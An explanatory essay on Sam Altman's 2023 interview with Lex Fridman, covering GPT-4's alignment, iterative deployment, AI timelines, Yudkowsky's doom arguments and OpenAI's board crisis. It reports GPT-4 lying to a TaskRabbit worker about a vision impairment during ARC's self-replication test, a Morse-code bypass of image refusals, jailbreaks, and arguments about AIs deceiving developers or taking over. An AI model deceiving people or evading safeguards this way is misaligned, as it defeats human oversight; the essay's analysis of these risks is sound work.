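# Sam Altman's March 2023 interview with Lex Fridman: GPT-4, AGI, risk and what followed

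## March 2023: GPT-4 and the case for releasing AI early

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On Monday 20 March 2023 he spoke with the podcast host Lex Fridman about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released the Tuesday before. The date comes from Altman's remark, in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, that the model had been out for six days. Fridman published the recording, which lasts two hours and 28 minutes, on 25 March as episode *#367* (2023) of his podcast.

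ChatGPT had come out only in November 2022, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power and the make-up of the training data, on grounds of competition and safety. The interview is therefore one of the fuller accounts from that spring of how Altman thought about the risks of AI, the speed of progress and control over the technology. Much of what he told Fridman concerned policies he could carry out, so his words can be compared with what OpenAI later did.

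OpenAI's declared aim is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement OpenAI published in February 2023, defines AGI as AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans". Altman thought specific definitions were starting to matter, but he gave Fridman nothing more exact and fell back on knowing AGI when he saw it. Alignment, which also comes up throughout the conversation, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

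### What GPT-4 was, and what it lacked

OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Altman said that this "base model" passes tests and contains plenty of knowledge but is hard to use. So OpenAI shows people two of its outputs, asks which is better, and uses the answers to train the model further. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, the raters' rankings first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much the average rater would like a given output. GPT-4 then learns to produce outputs that score well. Altman was struck by how little data RLHF takes.

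The method aligns a model with the preferences of whoever rates its outputs. Altman said the raters' bias was the one that made him most nervous, and that choosing raters was the part of the process OpenAI understood least well. He wanted society to agree on very broad limits for AI systems, with countries and individual users free to adjust them inside those limits. His ideal was a sort of constitutional convention of everyone on earth, though he admitted this was impractical.

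Altman described GPT-4 as a very early AI, slow and buggy, and compared it to the first computers. He said it was "definitely not an AGI" and that if he read a science fiction novel in which the AGI was GPT-4, he would think it was a bad book. OpenAI's test results explain why people were arguing about whether it was an AGI. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Yet its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the coding site Leetcode. A year later, in another interview with Fridman, Altman said of GPT-4, "I think it kind of sucks", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*.

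Altman thought large language models led part of the way to AGI, but that "other super important things" were missing, and he did not know what they were. He doubted that a body was among them. His test for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was whether a system could add significantly to scientific knowledge by discovering new fundamental science. He expected this to require important extensions of the GPT approach, but said he could believe it if an oracle told him that some future GPT-10 had turned out to be a true AGI with only small new ideas.

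### The argument for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger systems to the public and learning from each. Altman's case for it starts with the limits of in-house testing. He said that outsiders find abilities and weaknesses OpenAI could never have found internally, and that the world's "collective intelligence and creativity" would beat the company and all the testers it could hire. OpenAI did accurately predict GPT-4's final error in predicting text, by fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the results of much smaller models. Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the error, and c is a floor that more computing does not remove. But OpenAI could not tell from this error what millions of people would do with the model.

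Altman argued that if some faults surface only after release, it is better to find them while systems are weak. "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low," he told Fridman. Early release also gives people outside OpenAI time to get used to AI, pass regulation and work out new norms, which Altman called a huge part of why the company deploys as it does. He feared a long silence after which somebody would "drop a super powerful AGI all at once on the world". Because he wanted change to be gradual, he also preferred that AGI arrive soon and then develop slowly.

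Some evidence supports the first part of the argument. OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers in training GPT-4. The new model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy, though a stronger base model may account for part of the gain. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI thanked Shane Jones, a software engineer, for finding that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests written in Morse code that it refused in plain English, which is the sort of fault Altman had in mind.

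The case for early release also depends on people noticing faults in use, and Altman gave an example of one they might miss. He named disinformation among his current worries, asked how anyone would know if language models were directing the conversation on Twitter, and answered that we wouldn't. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage would be a harder case of the same problem.

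OpenAI also has to be able to fix the problems users find, and with GPT-4 it could do so only in part. The company trained the model on people's attempts to get around its rules, which made it more robust but did not stop "jailbreaks", prompts that lead a model to ignore its restrictions. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the base model, changes how a model behaves but does not remove its underlying ability to produce harmful content.

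Finally, the company has to be able to withdraw a release. "We can turn an API off," Altman said, referring to the connection through which other software uses the model. That works for a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, but not for models that anyone can download and run. Altman was certain that capable models of that kind, with few or no safety controls, would soon exist. Switching GPT-4 off also wouldn't undo the competition it had prompted. OpenAI's own analysis found that the model's international impact would most likely come through greater demand for rival products in other countries.

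These assumptions were reasonable enough for a chatbot in 2023, but they get weaker as systems become more capable. OpenAI partly conceded this in its February statement. It wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. It did not specify what would count as such a shift.

### How OpenAI released GPT-4

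OpenAI's early release of GPT-4 still came after months of testing. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers the same month. In its announcement of 14 March 2023, which Willison (2023) quoted on his weblog, OpenAI said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model using lessons from those testers and from ChatGPT.

More than 50 outside experts worked as "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its flaws. Their fields included alignment research, cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably influenced what they looked for.

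When asked how to kill the most people with only $1, an early version of GPT-4 listed hypothetical methods, while the version OpenAI launched apologized and declined. The changes were less effective for another prompt, which requested a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not remove. The early version suggested euphemisms, and the launch version still produced a sentence declaring strong dislike of people who follow Judaism. Fridman read parts of both examples aloud. OpenAI picked them by hand, so they illustrate the kinds of change it made but not how often each kind of answer occurred.

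The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4 was ineffective at this. In one exercise, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

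ARC's result is less reassuring than it first looks, because its researchers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. That version had a longer context (it could take in more text at once) and sometimes solved problems better. Limits in both areas had helped hold the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version itself before anyone could make a reliable judgment, but the company released GPT-4 before that happened.

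In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI worried that releasing the model might push rivals to hurry, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI closer. It gave this "acceleration risk" as one reason for its six months of safety work. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would publicizing GPT-4 less than GPT-3. OpenAI still launched in March. It described its forecasting as experimental and gave no figure for how much the delay would have helped, so the forecast does not prove that the launch was a mistake. But OpenAI had the forecast before the launch, and Altman did not mention it when he explained the release to Fridman.

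### Can alignment improve faster than capability?

Altman told Fridman that one thing he cared about was "that our degree of alignment increases faster than our rate of capability progress". He was describing a goal, but he added that GPT-4 represented reasonable progress toward it and was the most capable and most aligned model OpenAI had released. In *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, a commentator on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, quoted the sentence without its opening words, so it reads as a boast. But the commentator reasonably asks what a degree of alignment is and how anyone could compare it with a rate of capability progress.

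OpenAI's published figures can be used to compare progress in alignment with progress in capability. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%, a fall by a factor of almost nine. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the share of wrong answers fell from 30% to 13.6%, a factor of about two, so by that comparison alignment was well ahead. But GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as requests for medical advice, only 29% more often than GPT-3.5, while it solved 39% more of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, which puts capability ahead. The result depends on the choice of tests, and Altman didn't specify any when he stated the goal. The alignment figures also describe only behavior on prompts that somebody thought to write, in a model too weak to do much harm on its own, so they are poor evidence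 about a system strong enough to do so.

Altman said that alignment and capability are "very close", that better techniques for one improve the other, and that RLHF may not be mostly an alignment method, since it makes a system more usable. OpenAI's results only partly support this. The base model and the RLHF model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's resistance to common falsehoods but damaged its calibration. The base model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, and after RLHF the match was much worse. RLHF seems to have mostly changed how the model used what it already knew. If the two kinds of progress are so closely linked, it is hard to see how to calculate the ratio between them, which OpenAI had said in February should increase.

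Altman also said that RLHF works "for our current scale", but that he did not think anyone had yet discovered how to align a very powerful system. The LessWrong commentator gave him credit for admitting this. The lack of a known method limits what iterative deployment can achieve, because lessons from weak models help only if they carry over to strong ones. RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two outputs is better, and that becomes harder as the work gets more complex. OpenAI's plan in February was to use AI systems to help people judge outputs, and later to help invent better alignment techniques.

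### The objection about time

The commentator mainly objected to the pace, asking why OpenAI did not wait two or three years between launching ChatGPT and GPT-4 if it wanted to give the world time to adapt. It waited less than four months. Legislatures do not pass laws that quickly, and few schools or employers could have worked out what they thought of ChatGPT before GPT-4 arrived.

Altman can reply that keeping GPT-4 back for two or three years while research went on would have widened the gap between what OpenAI had and what the public knew about, making the eventual release closer to the sudden shock he wanted to avoid. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about three months before ChatGPT came out, and it released the weaker system first while it tested the stronger one. This is a better reply than the one the commentator expected from Altman, that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful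 rivals.

Altman's case for early release is a fair answer to the criticism that OpenAI should have held back a finished model, but not to the criticism that it was building models too fast. He takes the pace of training as given, though OpenAI set its own pace. In February, the company had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. Altman's case is incomplete if such a slowdown was feasible in 2023, and considerably stronger if other developers would have carried on regardless.

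## Short timelines, slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's warning

Lessons from weak AI systems help only if people have time to apply them before strong systems arrive. Discussions of AI risk split that time into two parts. "Timelines" refers to the time until AGI arrives, so short timelines mean AGI is coming soon. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one days to months.

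### Altman's two-by-two table

Fridman told Altman that he had grown more worried about a fast takeoff since ChatGPT and GPT-4. Altman asked him to pick the safest of four possible worlds, in which takeoff starts either next year or in 20 years and lasts either one year or ten. Fridman felt starting now was safer, and Altman agreed. In The Singju Post's transcript, Altman calls short timelines with a slow takeoff "the most likely good world". He said OpenAI optimized itself to have the most impact in that world and tried to push toward it.

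The table below sets out his numbers. The totals are simple additions that Altman did not make himself.

| | Slow takeoff (ten years) | Fast takeoff (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines (starts next year) | Altman's "most likely good world"; takeoff over in 11 years | Altman "very afraid"; over in 2 years |
| Long timelines (starts in 20 years) | Harder to bring about, according to Altman; over in 30 years | Altman "very afraid"; over in 21 years |

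Altman was ranking these worlds by safety. He gave no date for AGI, and "next year" was only an example.

Altman would rather have 11 years until the end of takeoff, ten of them with AGI to study, than 21 years in which takeoff starts late and goes fast, leaving only the last year with AGI. Giving up those ten years overall is reasonable if people learn much more from real systems than from theory.

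But a late, slow takeoff looks better still, since it offers the same ten years with AGI and 19 more years to prepare. Altman's main objection was that "in the longer timelines, it's harder to have a slow takeoff". His preference for early AGI depends heavily on that claim, which he did not explain to Fridman.

### Compute overhang and coordination

Altman had given OpenAI's reasons a month earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (24 February 2023). He used the same two-by-two table and wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with slow takeoff the safest box. He added that shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier and would probably make takeoff slower because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

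A compute overhang is existing computing hardware that a new AI method could use at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the available hardware doubles every two years. If researchers discover a method ten years later than they might have, they have 2^5, or 32, times as much hardware to use it on. They could immediately run 32 times as many copies of the system, or train a far larger one. Had they discovered the method ten years earlier, they would have had to wait for the extra hardware, and everyone else could have watched the system improve in the meantime.

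Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reconstructed a fuller version in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), an essay on the statement, though he stressed that he was guessing at OpenAI's thinking. He wrote that people could probably cope with an AI that had an IQ of 200, and learn a lot from it, but might not cope with one that had an IQ of 1,000. If researchers have already found the best algorithms, getting from 200 to 1,000 takes more hardware, which is slow to buy and hard to hide. If they have neglected algorithms, the IQ 200 system might find the missing ones and improve quickly on the machines it already has.

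One weakness of the argument is that it ignores AI developers' effect on the stock of hardware. They buy chips, and their success encourages others to buy more. Suppose that a race between developers makes the stock double every year instead of every two. It then grows 32-fold in five years, so a method discovered at that point has as much hardware available as one discovered after ten years without the race. The world loses five years without reducing the overhang. OpenAI could reply that hardware already running large models is not idle, so the next model causes less of a jump. But a much more efficient method could still be run on all of those machines at once, which is the case the argument is supposed to cover.

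OpenAI also said in its statement that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition began slowly, the company expected the final stages to go pretty fast. It thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

This makes OpenAI's other reason, easier coordination, more important. OpenAI's statement did not explain why short timelines would make coordination easier. Presumably a few companies can reach an agreement now more easily than the many that could afford to build AGI later. Alexander suggested a related argument, that careful developers should keep their lead over careless ones until dangerous systems are near, and only then use it for safety work.

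He doubted any such lead would last. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. Microsoft, OpenAI's commercial partner, did not seem to want a truce. On 7 February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Yudkowsky quoted the remark in TIME as a sign of how far the industry was from taking the danger seriously. Launching ChatGPT probably shortened timelines, but it also set off competition that makes coordination harder.

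Short timelines also leave less time for alignment research. Alexander called this "burning timeline". The forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left for research from twenty years to eight, though Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted. The alignment researchers he had talked to already had all the work they could handle with existing models. Stronger models might make their work somewhat more productive, but the researchers would have preferred to understand the current ones first.

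Alexander thought giving up years now makes sense only if it buys time later, that later time is worth much more, and companies and governments then use it well. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and keeps drilling until then. He still welcomed the statement, but wanted OpenAI to add firm conditions for when its promises would take effect.

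OpenAI's case for a slow takeoff is strong, since more time at each level of capability gives people more chances to notice and fix problems. Its case for short timelines is much weaker. Compute overhang is a real argument for them, but nobody at OpenAI showed that it outweighed the lost research time, and a company that wants to build AGI soon has an obvious interest in believing that it does.

### Yudkowsky's case

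Fridman asked Altman for the strongest version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that AI will probably kill everyone. Altman didn't try to reconstruct it. He said some of Yudkowsky's work had significant logical flaws, but he recommended one blog post on why alignment is so hard. Although he disagreed with a lot of the post, he found it "well-reasoned and thoughtful and very worth reading".

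Altman did not name the post, but it was very likely Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. Two days later, Altman tweeted a link to it with the words "Plenty I disagree with here, but important and well worth reading", according to upcarta, a site that collects people's recommendations. The identification is based on the similarity between that tweet and his remarks in the interview.

Yudkowsky's standard for success in *AGI Ruin* is low. He would accept an AGI that carried out some enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible, and expects that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He worries that people will have to build one without the long series of failures from which engineers usually learn what works.

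He calls this the problem of the "first critical try". Above some level of ability, an unaligned AI could kill everyone. It might, for example, design microscopic machines and pay someone over the internet to assemble the first parts, or hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but after the first serious failure above that level nobody would be left to correct the mistake. In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI wouldn't have to hate people, because an AI that was merely indifferent to them could find other uses for their atoms.

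Second, Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn only so much from weaker systems. They cannot train an AI by letting it try something lethal and then marking the attempt as wrong. They have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and hope that the good behavior carries over to situations where mistakes are dangerous. Machine learning researchers call this kind of change between training and use a distributional shift, and models often behave unexpectedly after one. Yudkowsky expects the shift to be very large because a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one never had. Some problems might not appear in weak systems at all, and others might return after developers thought they had fixed them.

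Deception is Yudkowsky's clearest example. A system that understood its situation well enough could behave well so that its developers would trust it. Its good behavior in tests would then be weak evidence of what it would do later, and further training might only teach it to pretend better. Yudkowsky reasoned that if deception appears about midway through the list of such problems, around half of them will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. Developers could try to create the problems early, in a laboratory, but they would need to foresee all the dangerous ones, and their solutions would have to keep working in far more capable systems.

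Yudkowsky also expects events to move quickly. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed humanity's accumulated knowledge of the game in about a day, so he sees no reason for AI to slow down at human level. He also expects that once the leading developer can build something that could destroy the world, five others will be able to within two years, so in his view a careful company can't solve the problem by keeping its own systems weak.

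Much of this applies directly to RLHF, the method OpenAI used on GPT-4. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he later told the audience that pressing "thumbs up" when people think things went right does not produce a mind that keeps its good intentions once it is smarter than its trainers.

### Altman's answer

Altman told Fridman there was "some chance of that". He thought it was important to acknowledge the risk so that people would put enough effort into preventing it, and he agreed that this required new techniques. But he said many predictions about AI had been wrong, including those about which parts of safety would be hard. Much of the early theory dated from before people believed in deep learning, let alone large language models, and in his view its supporters had not updated it enough. He wanted much more technical alignment work, using the new models.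 The only way he knew to solve such a problem was to iterate, learn early, and limit "the number of one-shot-to-get-it-right scenarios".

Altman's point about old theory is fair, but it does little to weaken *AGI Ruin*, because Yudkowsky wrote the post in 2022 and aimed its argument about distributional shift at the way developers were already training their models. Limiting the number of situations that people must get right the first time is also useful, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only one such situation.

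Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had made this objection before the interview. Altman sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that OpenAI had to deploy weaker systems to "avoid" a one-shot scenario. Soares commented that this would not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and that it struck him as a rationalization for continuing enjoyable work. In the published version, OpenAI promised only to "minimize" such scenarios, and Altman's wording to Fridman was similarly modest.

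Soares also doubted that releasing models continuously would smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw. He wrote that if progress in capability paused, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to catch up on, including understanding what goes on inside existing models. He praised OpenAI for promising to treat the risks as existential, but did not think it was on course to keep that promise. He felt that Altman had reworded passages to accommodate more views without engaging much with the arguments behind them.

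The best defense of Altman's approach is that developers may never have to make the enormous leap that Yudkowsky describes. A LessWrong user called lc made this case in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. lc argued that developers need alignment techniques that carry over from each model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, rather than all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. The sudden jump in capability that Yudkowsky expected had not happened by spring 2026, although AI developers were already using their models heavily in research. lc, who is not an alignment researcher, agreed with most of *AGI Ruin* but complained that it relied too heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", since Yudkowsky never said how powerful.

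Commenters on lc's post replied that danger can rise suddenly even when capability rises smoothly. A model might be slightly too weak to deceive its developers, and an ordinary upgrade might make its successor just capable enough to do so without being caught. Years of safe upgrades would not show that the next one was safe. This seems right, and it is the part of Yudkowsky's case that Altman's answer does not refute. But the same uncertainty counts against Yudkowsky's confidence, because nobody can tell how much useful safety work developers can get out of AI systems before the systems reach an unknown threshold.

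### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Four days after Fridman released the Altman interview, an open letter called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little, and he published his own proposal in TIME the same day. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about artificial intelligence to GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Thirty years is the total for long timelines and slow takeoff in Altman's table, and nearly three times the total for the combination Altman preferred. Yudkowsky also thought that OpenAI's plan to use future AI systems for alignment research was reason enough to panic.

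Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. Governments would track the chips and be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data center that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. After readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional attacks, which countries should be ready to carry out even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

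Yudkowsky was Fridman's next guest, in episode #368. They talked for more than three hours, including about 50 minutes on how AGI might kill people. In 2025 he and Soares made their case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarized it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, would be "a death sentence".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book's argument cannot be falsified. They have a stake in the dispute, since they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Still, their objection is similar to lc's and has some merit. A theory about what happens above an unspecified level of intelligence is hard to test below that level, so it is poor grounds for near certainty that everyone will die. That does not make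 the danger small, and it is also hard to test for a failure that appears only once by learning from each release.

### The worries that need no superintelligence

Altman told Fridman that it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid" of AGI, and that he empathized with people who were very afraid. His worries at the time were disinformation and economic shocks "at a level far beyond anything we're prepared for". Neither requires superintelligence or a machine that deceives its makers, and he thought both got too little attention.

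Altman suggested countering disinformation with regulation and more powerful AI to detect it, and he wanted people to start trying a lot of things very soon. Trial and error suits this danger better than it suits the one Yudkowsky describes, because a society can survive a wave of disinformation and then respond to it.

Altman was more hopeful about work in the long run. He expected people to keep wanting status, drama and a sense of being useful, and to find new ways of getting them at a far higher standard of living. He may be right, but his worry about economic shocks would still apply, because shocks do their harm in the years before people find those new ways.

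## Who controls OpenAI: the 2023 assurances, the board crisis and the restructuring

In February 2023, OpenAI suggested slowing down at critical moments. Doing so would cost money, so the suggestion means little unless somebody at the company can order a slowdown against investors' wishes. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI's nonprofit could. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says the nonprofit is "still fully in charge", with voting control over the business and the power to cancel its equity or merge it with another organization.

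Altman also said he thought he was relatively good at not giving in to pressure for its own sake. He said it would be really bad for any one person to control AGI, and that he neither had nor wanted special voting power or control of OpenAI's board. He wanted decisions about who runs the technology to become more democratic over time, but admitted that OpenAI hadn't figured out how.

### The capped-profit structure

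OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but, according to Altman, failed to raise enough money as one. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a limited return from this "capped-profit" company, and anything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. Altman said the cap was "much, much lower" for new investors by 2023.

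For example, an early investor who put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, could collect at most $1 billion. If the stake were worth $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it were worth $300 million, the investor would keep all of it.

The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, as a company that built AGI might. OpenAI explained in its February statement that it did not want an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Below the cap, investors had the usual reasons to want fast growth, and the nonprofit's board was the main protection against that pressure.

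By November 2023 that board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever served with three independent directors who held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said a board review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The board gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and expected Brockman to stay at the company. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures,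 including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

Altman described the weekend to Fridman in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He said he quickly accepted his dismissal and was already thinking about a new research project when OpenAI's executives told him on Friday evening that they would fight the board's decision. On Saturday morning, two directors called to ask whether they could discuss his return. He thought a deal was close on Sunday evening, but the board then appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Altman called this the low point of the affair.

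By Monday, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had offered jobs to Altman and the whole OpenAI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

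The board agreed to Altman's return on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to messages Altman and Taylor sent to staff after Altman's return. Altman didn't get his seat back until March 2024. But he told Fridman that he had needed new directors to come back, and that he had suggested Taylor before that weekend. The old board suggested Summers.

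### What the directors alleged

Toner gave her fullest early account on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors.

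One of Toner's complaints was that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman didn't dispute this, but replied that the launch was a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that checks her claims one by one, accepts this one as true but doubts that it shows misconduct, since hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be important. That is fair to Altman, but he himself argued for releasing AI early because the public finds things the company can't foresee, and the board can't weigh that risk if it learns of a launch only afterwards.

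Toner also complained that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because that was quickest, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. Altman gave up ownership in 2024.

Toner's two most serious charges are harder to settle. She said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, without giving details. She also said he lied to other directors to get her removed, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic. The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Altman had told directors that McCauley wanted Toner out, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection.

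More evidence came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). His 52-page memo accused Altman of undermining executives and setting them against one another. In his October 2025 deposition, he confirmed that the memo contained screenshots (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Toner testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause" and that Altman had resisted the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

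The memo shows that the directors had more to consider than a quarrel over Toner's paper. It doesn't prove that its accusations were true, and Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

### The new board's review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

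WilmerHale criticized the old board for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. But the firm also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons and that the directors had acted within their discretion. According to the summary, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

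Altman's supporters could fairly cite the finding that his conduct did not require dismissal as a reason to keep him, but it doesn't settle whether he misled the directors. The full report also remained private, and the summary came from a committee of two men who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The finding about product safety doesn't contradict Toner either. She complained that the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety, which would matter even if every product so far had been safe.

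### Why the dismissal did not hold

The nonprofit used the legal power Altman had described to Fridman, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. Without its researchers, OpenAI would have been worth very little to the nonprofit or anyone else. Many employees also held equity in the for-profit company, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back as well as loyalty to him.

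Altman conceded much of this in March 2024. He told Fridman that the board's legal ability to fire him hadn't quite worked in practice, and that this was a governance failure of its own. He also said that a nonprofit's board doesn't "really answer to anyone but themselves", although he had presented the same independence as a safeguard a year earlier. He said he would like OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole.

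Another explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. It had a 52-page memo, yet it gave the staff a single vague sentence, and its interim chief executive was still asking for evidence days later. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", but within two days of the dismissal she was campaigning for his return. Toner, quoted in TechYes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, said in the board's defense that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine it if he had suspected anything. That explains why the directors kept the plan secret from him until Friday, but not why they still hadn't made their case to the staff by Monday.

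The episode shows that the board's control depended on persuading employees and a commercial partner who stood to gain from OpenAI's growth, so "fully in charge" is too strong a description. A better-prepared board might well have won, so this doesn't prove that the nonprofit could never remove a chief executive. But a real safety emergency could be harder still, because the directors might have to act quickly on information they couldn't publish.

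### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Leike resigned in May 2024. According to Hetzner, he had concluded that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team with more than three of its four years remaining. Within weeks the company formed a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman left the committee that September.

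Also in May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their vested equity under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. Altman had told Fridman that the power to cancel equity helped OpenAI make unusual decisions in the public interest, but the company was using a similar threat to discourage criticism. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it.

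Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

### The end of the profit caps

OpenAI's new board decided the mission needed far more capital than the capped-profit structure could attract. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have owned shares in it without controlling it. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, the board agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

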